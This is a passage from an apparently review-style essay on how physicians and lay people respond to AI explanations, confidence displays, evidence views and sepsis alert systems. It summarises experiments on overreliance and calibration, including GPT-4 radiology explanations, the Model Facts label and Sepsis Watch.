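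Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors, but the table gives little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations as with short answers. The explanations seem better at preventing errors only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed far too readily when its first entry was wrong. Each rate also depends on only a few cases, since the step-by-step version was wrong about just four patients.

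Some of the advantage must come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it explained its steps and 15 when it gave a short answer. One extra correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' score by up to five points, which is most of the 7.2-point difference. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same classifier's predictions for every display.

Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group after accounting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right (p = 0.016). In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over short answers was 7.0 points but no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081).

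They also analysed only the patients for whom all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation and 95.8% with the list. The step-by-step explanation no longer had a significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues object, correctly, that this leaves out the patients for whom AI support made the most difference. But these are the only cases in which every group received equally good advice, and on them radiologists given the list, which had looked harmful, scored at least as well as those given the step-by-step explanation.

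The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included brief reasons, while the step-by-step version averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compares a long explanation with a short one, and can't show how much an explanation would help radiologists compared with seeing only the name of a disease.

In one published example of what the radiologists received, the patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer elsewhere. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed metastatic melanoma of the eye in its first sentence and then listed its reasons. Those reasons came too late to have influenced the diagnosis, so they justify it but don't show how GPT-4 reached it.

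A radiologist could check most of them against the case. One heading reads "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description says only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, not what the tissue showed. The diagnosis was right, but a reader who skimmed the headings could have believed that a laboratory had confirmed it.

The radiologists found all three kinds of output about equally helpful. As in the Pavia study, asking for their opinions would have revealed little about how the formats affected their diagnoses.

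### More persuasion, no better judgement

Explanations written to persuade have been even less successful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Each person made 20 predictions, either about whether students would pass a class or about whether people earned more than a certain income. They had help from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some saw only its prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot.

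The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and somewhat more often with mildly persuasive ones. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

Explanations increased reliance on the AI without producing more right answers, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. With the prediction alone, people followed the AI noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong. The most persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

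Clinicians know far more about sepsis than these participants knew about students' grades, so the experiment is closer to the half of Xu and colleagues' research that involved lay people. It still shows that a language model's explanation can increase reliance on wrong advice even when the explanation is neutral rather than manipulative.

Marusich and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model turned SHAP scores into stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw scores in 93% of cases, and understood the model's reasoning much better. The stories did not change how often users' decisions matched the AI's.

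Lack and colleagues theorise that written reasoning might invite deference because steps that resemble a person thinking aloud make a system seem capable of judgement. People then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. The steps alone don't cause deference, just as people don't ask someone to calculate a drug dose merely because that person can think.

Lack and colleagues contrast chatbots with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction, because they can see when the cycle actually ends. Readers can't check a chatbot's fluent paragraph this way, and few look for a way to check it. Lack and colleagues cite a figure of less than 1% for the share of people who click through to a source from Google's AI summaries.

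The theory fits Xu and colleagues' lay participants well. It would also explain why the physicians were more cautious, since they had their own knowledge to compare with the AI's. But Lack and colleagues did not run an experiment, and feedback may help less than the washing machine example suggests. Marusich and colleagues told participants the right answer after every prediction, and explanations still increased their reliance on the AI.

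### Reconciling the results

The two clinical experiments conflict less than they appear to, because a true benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both. Among Xu and colleagues' physicians, the effect of adding a written explanation to a prediction could be anything from a large loss to a gain of 4.4 points. Among Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, the benefit of a step-by-step explanation over a short answer could be as small as 0.3 points, and this result includes the effect of better advice.

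A real difference may remain, and the readers' expertise could account for part of it. The radiologists, working in their own field, could compare each step with a written description and a scan, and they knew which findings mattered. The primary care physicians had only a photograph and were working outside their specialty. Lay people could see that a mole was uneven but didn't know whether that was unusual. An explanation is most likely to help a reader who can check its facts and knows how much they matter.

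The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. In radiology, the steps can point out a detail of the case that the reader has overlooked, as the clinic questionnaire did for the Danish psychologists. With a single photograph, the reader has already seen everything, so the explanation mostly adds an interpretation. On the ward, the detail worth mentioning would be how old the lactate result is.

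Whether persuasion helps depends on the quality of the advice. Xu and colleagues describe related research in which primary care physicians used an AI that was right only 47% of the time, and the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin widened. In Xu and colleagues' own experiment, which used a more accurate AI, the gap narrowed. A hospital can't assume that an explanation shown to help in one experiment will also help with a weaker model or with patients for whom the model performs poorly.

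The evidence is mixed on whether doctors should see advice before or after making their own judgment. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' recommendation that doctors decide first. Both findings could arise because doctors who have already made a judgment are less likely to change it, whether the advice is right or wrong. If so, asking them to decide first protects them from a poor model but also deprives them of some of the benefit of a good one.

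Both clinical experiments also used models from 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-4V, and current models are much more accurate. Marusich and colleagues compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of newer models and did not expect the newer ones to produce a very different pattern, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

Greater AI accuracy alone would make written explanations look more helpful, even if people were no better at judging them. Suppose an AI were right about 95% of moles and its explanations affected lay people as GPT-4V's did. People who read the explanations would then be about four points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, compared with about three in the experiment. Those who read the explanations would still follow more of the AI's mistakes than those who didn't.

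## Experiments with reliability figures, sources and alternatives

A language model can write persuasive reasons for both right and wrong recommendations. Other information can give a doctor grounds to hold back, such as a low accuracy figure, a trial in very different patients or strong evidence for another diagnosis. Researchers have tested the effects of several of these kinds of information, though mostly on members of the public doing tasks such as estimating incomes or house prices. The largest experiment with doctors was on outcome feedback.

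### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

A screen can show how often the AI has been right overall, how confident it is in the current prediction, or how often it was right in similar past cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these with showing the prediction alone. The 272 participants were US adults recruited online, not as clinicians. They used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice judgements, each participant made 40 for a bonus, and they learned the right answer every time.

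The AI was right in 80% of cases. For four of its eight mistakes, its confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both below 80%, which served as a warning. For the other four, both figures were misleadingly high.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Odds of following a mistake with a low figure | Odds of following a mistake with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
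| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

(The odds are relative to people who saw only the prediction. Those for overall accuracy could be due to chance.)

Knowing that the AI was right 80% of the time made people follow it more often but barely changed their scores. People who saw its confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than those without AI. They scored just 2.5 to 3.5 points higher than people who saw only the prediction, and the paper doesn't report whether those differences were significant.

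*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) uses this experiment to recommend designs for clinical software. Its abstract correctly reports that showing people the AI's overall accuracy didn't help, while showing its accuracy on similar cases did. But it calls the similar-case figure especially valuable when the AI was confidently wrong. In those cases, people who saw the figure were more likely to follow the mistake than people who saw only the prediction. They outperformed only the people who saw the AI's confidence, and that difference was not significant. The abstract also omits that the confidence group had the highest score.

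There is little evidence on how doctors use such figures. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* found no difference in improvement between two groups of cardiologists. Its discussion suggests that knowing the model was more accurate than they were may not have been enough to change their minds.

### Choosing the similar cases

Behzad and colleagues defined similarity by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict when the AI would be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, for instance about age and then working hours. People who end up in the same group count as similar, and the screen shows the share of that group for whom the AI was right.

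This differs from finding the 100 past patients who most resemble the current one, because two patients can look alike to a doctor and still fall into groups with very different error rates. The tree also doesn't have to use the same inputs as the model it checks. A hospital could record recent seizures and add them to the tree's inputs without rebuilding the sepsis model. The tree could then separate the alerts that are right 5% of the time from the rest.

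This requires many past cases. The tree in the income experiment had 517 nodes and sorted people into 259 final groups. The training data covered almost 138,000 people, or about 530 per group on average. A hospital that sorted 1,000 past alerts into 259 groups would have about four in each, and the accuracy measured in a group of four can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Even much larger groups can leave a doctor unsure what to do. If 12 of 100 similar alerts were sepsis, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%, which spans the 10% treatment threshold in the invented case. Merging groups gives steadier figures, but the average then covers patients who are less like the doctor's own.

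Searching for groups in which a model does badly also turns up some where it did badly by chance. A model is also usually more accurate on its training data than on new cases. The income model, for example, was right 90% of the time on its training data and 80% on new cases. A hospital should therefore calculate the figures from patients whose data was not used to train the model or build the tree.

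### Confidence displays

Software can calculate confidence for every prediction without looking up past cases. For the income model, which combined many decision trees, confidence was the average probability the trees gave to the predicted answer. The number is useful only if it is related to how often the model is right.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether its answer is right. They gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one alone, people saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time, about twice as often as people in a pilot. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's right answers were labelled high confidence or its wrong answers low confidence,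 but by only two points when the labels were reversed.

Everyone saw confidence labels, so the experiment can't show whether labels are better than no labels. The good labels were also better than any real model could produce, because they matched the correctness of every answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, and nothing on the screen shows which ones. Calibration therefore can't remove the confident mistakes that misled people in the income experiment, but it can keep them as rare as the stated confidence implies.

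*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people probabilities did not reliably help them. None of the participants were clinicians. On visual puzzles, scores ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the types of AI support. People who saw probabilities scored highest, but the differences were not significant. On verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, people scored 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% with the prediction alone.

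Written explanations improved people's judgement of the AI's answers on the logic questions, though they hadn't when lay people examined moles. People who read a language model's reasoning scored 72.5%, while the AI alone scored 60%. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, they accepted more of its right answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%). Each group had only 20 people, but Fok and Weld's argument about verification would explain the result, since a reader can check every step of the reasoning against a logic question but can't check a diagnosis in the same way.

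### Learning from outcomes

Doctors might work out a tool's reliability by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient recovered.

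The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug's true effectiveness was the difference between these rates, or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero.

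| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. This conclusion is a little harsh for the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone can make the recovery rates differ by up to about 28 percentage points, so even a careful statistician could not have ruled out that the labels were informative.

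The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to excuse. The average physician in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, enough to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as their ratings. In both experiments, the rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, as you would expect if physicians counted recoveries after treatment and did not consider how many patients recover without it. The labels made that comparison harder, because in the first experiment the average physician left only three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

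The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because doctors learn to follow established classifications. All the physicians saw the labels and the outcomes, so the experiments can't show how much worse they would have done without feedback.

Feedback on a ward is less clear than in these experiments. If a patient with a sepsis alert recovers after antibiotics, the doctor may never learn whether the patient had sepsis. One doctor will also see few alerts that follow a seizure, but the hospital can pool these alerts across all its doctors, review the diagnoses and show doctors how often the alerts were right. Vinas and colleagues did not test whether physicians would use a table of recovery rates compiled for them.

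### Sources next to the answer

In 2023, Yang and colleagues explored giving clinicians relevant medical literature alongside an AI's suggestion. For the invented patient, a published trial of early antibiotics would help the doctor judge the benefit of treatment but would not make the 12% estimate more or less believable.

The closest experiment on whether people use such evidence is about fact-checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some people also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw no explanation, only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Participants then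 chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and neither type of explanation significantly changed how often they accepted its verdicts. They said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more often than any other information. The documents may be why people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but this is untested because every group had them. People could also easily reject a verdict by doing more research, since that didn't require finding the right answer.

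In this study, 64% of participants read or at least opened both documents for every claim, probably partly because the text opened beside the verdict. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10 to 28% of people clicked the links. A hospital that wants doctors to check a guideline should therefore show the relevant passage on the screen instead of linking to a 90-page document.

Written explanations seemed to reduce checking. Among people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one. Reading fewer documents saves time if the explanation summarises them accurately, but a reader who stops at the explanation won't notice if it is inaccurate. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, and some people took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy. Clinicians should be able to see who wrote a source,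 when, and which patients it covers.

### Evidence for and against each option

Most decision support software gives one answer and the reasons for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that software instead give evidence for and against each possibility the person is considering, without necessarily recommending one. For the invented patient, the screen would show the evidence for and against both sepsis and the after-effects of a seizure. Miller accepts that a recommendation may still be best for some uses, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

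Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x,

weight of evidence = log [ P(x given h) / P(x given not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 80% of ward patients with sepsis have a raised lactate, compared with 20% of other patients. The ratio is 4, so a raised lactate multiplies the odds of sepsis by four, and its weight is the natural log of 4, about 1.4. Just after a seizure, nearly everyone has a raised lactate, so the ratio is close to 1 and the weight close to zero. The software can show this only if its input includes the seizure. The simple model that Le and colleagues used treats findings as independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If a seizure had raised both the lactate and the breathing rate, such a model would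 count the seizure's effect twice.

In the experiment, 302 lay people judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of them. One group saw its prediction and evidence about that prediction. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw evidence about all three price ranges but no prediction.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Gap |
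|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| Evidence for all three price ranges | 76% | 53% | 22 points |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

Seeing the evidence for every option made people better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Few of the explanations tested on clinicians have done this. People took no longer, and the probabilities they gave were also more accurate.

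Whether a hospital should copy the design depends on how good its model is. People who saw all the evidence agreed with the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw a recommendation, by 21 percentage points, but they also agreed with its right answers less often, by seven points. Even if everyone who rejected a mistake then found the right answer, the design would lead to fewer correct decisions overall once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. That calculation assumes that both effects stay the same size with a better model, which nobody has tested.

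The display can't correct misleading evidence either. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and all the participants who had to explain their choices picked medium. The sepsis display would fail in the same way if it presented the six-hour-old lactate as strong evidence.

Developers have started to adapt the approach to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows the evidence for and against different diagnoses of a skin lesion. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than reading a recommendation, and describes the approach as suited to important decisions for which people have time. A doctor choosing between possible causes of a long illness is more likely to have that time than a doctor responding to a sepsis alert.

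### Advice split by type of data

Another way to break down a single answer is to show what the AI concluded from each type of data. A system that reads X-rays and laboratory results could give a separate conclusion for each, so the doctor can see whether the two conclusions conflict.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half saw only the model's overall verdict. The other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and one based on details such as mileage. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

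| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement between the model's two verdicts as confirmation and ignored conflict between them. Agreement deserved little weight, partly because of how the researchers had chosen the cars and partly because the same model produced both verdicts and could make the same mistake twice. In other systems, agreement may be evidence that the answer is right, and it would then make sense to follow the answer more often when the verdicts agree.

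In the sepsis case, if the seizure caused both the high lactate and the fast breathing, the two signs would be equally weak confirmation of each other. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what a conflict implies about reliability, but have tested neither idea.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Designers can also change when people see the information rather than the information itself. Cognitive forcing, which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested in 2021, makes users think before they can accept an AI's answer. In the four versions Le and colleagues describe, users must ask for the AI's answer, commit to their own first, wait 30 seconds, or work from an explanation with the answer hidden. Such designs reduce overreliance, but they can take more time, and people trust and like them less.

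They can also make people reject good advice. In the house price experiment, hiding the prediction and showing only its explanation reduced overreliance as much as showing all the evidence did, but people disagreed with 41% of the correct predictions. Le and colleagues also cite studies in which radiologists who first made their own diagnosis made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were, which counts against Xu and colleagues' advice to diagnose first.

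Asking doctors to think harder about an AI doesn't necessarily help them judge it. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a study of 20 physicians in Japan, half of whom had to consider in each case how far to trust a diagnostic AI. That half got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians asked to consider their trust judged the AI correctly in 61.5% of cases. They got 54.5% of diagnoses right in those cases and 20.8% in the rest. Judging the AI well may well lead to better diagnoses, although the same pattern would appear if some cases were easier both to diagnose and to judge the AI on. With ten physicians in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from asking them to consider their trust.

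For a sepsis alert, making the doctor wait 30 seconds or hiding the answer would mostly be a nuisance. Briefly asking whether something else could have raised the lactate would take less time and direct the doctor to the seizure, but it would need testing too.

### The model facts label

Some of the information in a basis for action is the same for every patient, and a hospital can put it on a single page. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, proposed such a page, the Model Facts label, after a discussion at their hospital system. A team there had built a model to predict which new inpatients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss goals of care with them early. In that discussion, someone asked whether the model could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care.

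An earlier model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. They survived more often because doctors had sent them to intensive care, so using the model to choose who gets intensive care could have denied it to the patients who needed it.

The label gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, how it calculates the risk, how well it performed, how to use it, and warnings. The example label, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model outside the settings in which the team evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against letting the model assign treatment automatically. Each new hospital needs its own label with local results, which is sensible given how widely the Epic alerts varied. Most of these items also appear on the FDA's list, but the label puts more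 emphasis on when not to use the model.

Sendak and colleagues wrote that the Model Facts label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. They cited "Drug Facts" boxes as a good precedent. These are short summaries of a medicine's benefits and harms, and researchers have evaluated them in several randomised trials. The Model Facts label doesn't appear to have had a comparable trial with clinicians. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, where the label originated, nevertheless produces Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* notes that such documents are not yet widely used elsewhere.

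In interviews about the label, Dutch clinicians and AI experts told Mingels and colleagues that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if it is badly presented. The interviewees recommended practice sessions to help people remember it. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* found that most patients could easily read prototype labels for a heart device, but a readable label may still have no effect on decisions.

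A proper test of the label would be simple. Researchers could give clinicians a set of cases with risk scores, including some patients for whom the label says not to use the model, and give only half of the clinicians the label. If the label works, the clinicians who have it should disregard more of the unsuitable scores without disregarding more of the suitable ones. The researchers should also record how many clinicians open the label when it is one click away, since low use was one of the arguments against the US model cards.

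## Explanations in observed use and routine care

Most experiments record what clinicians decide before and after seeing an AI's advice, but not how they reached the second decision. A few researchers have studied this by asking clinicians to think aloud or by tracking their eyes. Hospitals that use AI every day can also provide evidence by following real patients, but they seldom set out to test the AI's explanations.

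### Thinking aloud over sepsis treatment

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians choose treatments for four sepsis cases taken from real hospital records. The AI recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It learned these recommendations from records of past treatments and whether the patients survived.

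Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw only the recommendation. For the third, they also saw SHAP feature scores, and for the fourth, a ranked list of five possible treatments, coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each. The researchers picked cases where the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

The clinicians found the AI more useful with feature scores than without (by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale), and said it increased their confidence more. But they chose exactly the treatment it recommended about 42% of the time with either display. Clinicians who hadn't seen the recommendation chose the same treatment 33% of the time. With only 24 decisions per display, the study could have missed a modest effect.

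The recordings show that agreement is a crude measure of how clinicians use advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan for every patient |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts and changed, rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it when unsure and overrode it when confident |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it for every patient |

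One negotiator had no objection to the vasopressor the AI recommended, but would have started with fluids and added the drug a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record that decision. The doctor in the invented sepsis case might similarly repeat the lactate first and give antibiotics if the result is still high.

The feature scores also showed why the model had put a patient in a particular group, when clinicians needed to know why patients in that group should get a particular treatment. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Another had assumed that the AI relied on the pressure in a large vein, didn't find it on the chart, and spent effort guessing where the recommendation came from.

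The ranked list came closer to giving clinicians a basis for action because it compared the recommendation with alternatives. One clinician called the comparison of outcomes the most convincing reason to change a decision. Others disliked seeing what their colleagues had done because they worried it could teach beginners common mistakes. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder with the list than without AI. Tiredness may have contributed, since the list always came last, but the list also gave them more to think about.

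Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would next collect more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluid would help. One would do this specifically if the AI recommended a different amount of fluid than they would give. The difference is useful to that clinician because it prompts a test whose result no explanation of the model could supply.

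Sivaraman and colleagues can't say whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knows what the best treatment for these patients was. If the fluids and vasopressors the AI recommends work only in combination, following part of the advice could be worse than following all or none of it.

### Where clinicians look

Having to talk through a decision can change how people make it, so *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used glasses that record where the wearer looks. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported the decisions from the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

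In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, read its chart and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw invented AI advice with four kinds of explanation on one screen. Each physician treated six patients, and the advice was dangerous for two of the six.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract of Festor and colleagues' paper gives 92% for unsafe advice, which includes cases where the physician only asked for senior help. Physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, about six of them without asking for help. The unsafe doses were extreme, which probably made them easier to catch than an antibiotic recommendation based on an old lactate result.

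Eye tracking produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. They fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but in so small a study that difference could be due to chance. The physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before the advice appeared, so they may have recognised an extreme dose without checking anything. Everyone saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would have caught fewer errors without them.

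Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness didn't correlate with how much they had looked at it. This is another reason to be wary of questionnaires about explanations, although a short explanation can be useful after a single glance.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* raises the possibility that explanations reduce checking. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, reviewed six AI suggestions for changing a rota with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. With reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, and the share spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Staff accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way, and their confidence barely changed.

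The paper concludes that the reasons replaced independent checking. They may have, but they also added text to the area with the suggestions, which could by itself raise that area's share of viewing time and lower the rota's. The total time people spent looking at the rota did not change reliably. The researchers also did not score whether each suggestion was good, so there is no way to tell whether the rota's smaller share of viewing time led to worse decisions.

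The same staff also saw forecasts of how many nurses the ward would need, with a shaded band for uncertainty. When asked which days were the most or least uncertain, they often picked a peak or trough of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the band was present. Clinicians say in interviews that they want to know how certain a model is, but they can misread a display of that uncertainty.

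In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested an explanation designed to encourage checking. Fifty-six medical students and doctors judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was wrong about six of the X-rays. Half the participants could open a card listing which part of the X-ray to inspect and what signs to look for. The card had no heatmap or confidence score.

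When the AI was wrong, people who had the card available switched their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds versus 4.3) and rejected more of the wrong recommendations (56.5% versus 51.2%, a difference of about nine out of 168). Han and colleagues rightly don't claim that the card improved accuracy, but the study is still one of the more encouraging for explanations, because the extra looking was greatest when the advice was wrong.

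Eye tracking can show where a clinician looked, but not whether they understood or believed what they saw. Frequent shifts in gaze could mean confusion or careful checking. Eye tracking is better at showing that an explanation went unused. If a doctor never looks at the time of the blood draw, displaying it can hardly have helped. To learn more than this, researchers need to record gaze together with clinicians' decisions on both right and wrong advice.

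### Sepsis alerts in routine care

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used Sepsis Watch since November 2018. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the system's deep learning model predicts whether a patient will meet the hospital's sepsis criteria within the next four hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital introduced the system in the emergency department.

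Duke's clinical leaders gave interpretability a low priority and were willing to give it up for alerts that were right more often. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes and is treated in largely the same way whatever the cause. This is sensible for an alert that only prompts someone to assess the patient. The Australian nurse would likewise respond to any alert, however poor the explanation.

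The alerts go to a rapid response nurse, whose job includes helping deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. On a tablet, the nurse sees a red card for each patient at high risk and a black card for each patient who already meets the criteria. The nurse then phones the emergency physician, who must confirm the diagnosis before the patient goes on the treatment list. The app also tracks which parts of the recommended treatment staff have ordered or completed. The screen is designed around what to do next and does not explain the score.

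The hospital focused mostly on other kinds of support. It ran the model silently for three months before launch, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alert threshold. They set the threshold to produce no more than about four high-risk alerts an hour, which they judged one nurse could handle. The nurses practised on a test version. Hospital managers wanted performance statistics, while frontline clinicians cared more about individual cases. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, which appears to describe the same model, reports a test of it on 39,786 hospital visits from a later period than the training data. A local test of this kind is more useful than an explanation of a single score to a doctor deciding how seriously to take an alert.

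Sendak and colleagues show that nurses kept using a model that didn't explain its scores, but don't report whether it affected patients. Their outcome figures all come from before the launch, when 51% of septic patients got antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. The hospital planned to compare outcomes before and after the launch, but that comparison couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the training or the nurse's phone call.

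*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, makes stronger claims for TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. It cites a prospective trial at several sites that found lower mortality, shorter organ failure and faster antibiotics. It contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model, which reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The Epic model had apparently learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

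The commentary gives much of the credit for TREWS to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it. It acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, what they predict and how much support hospitals gave them, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

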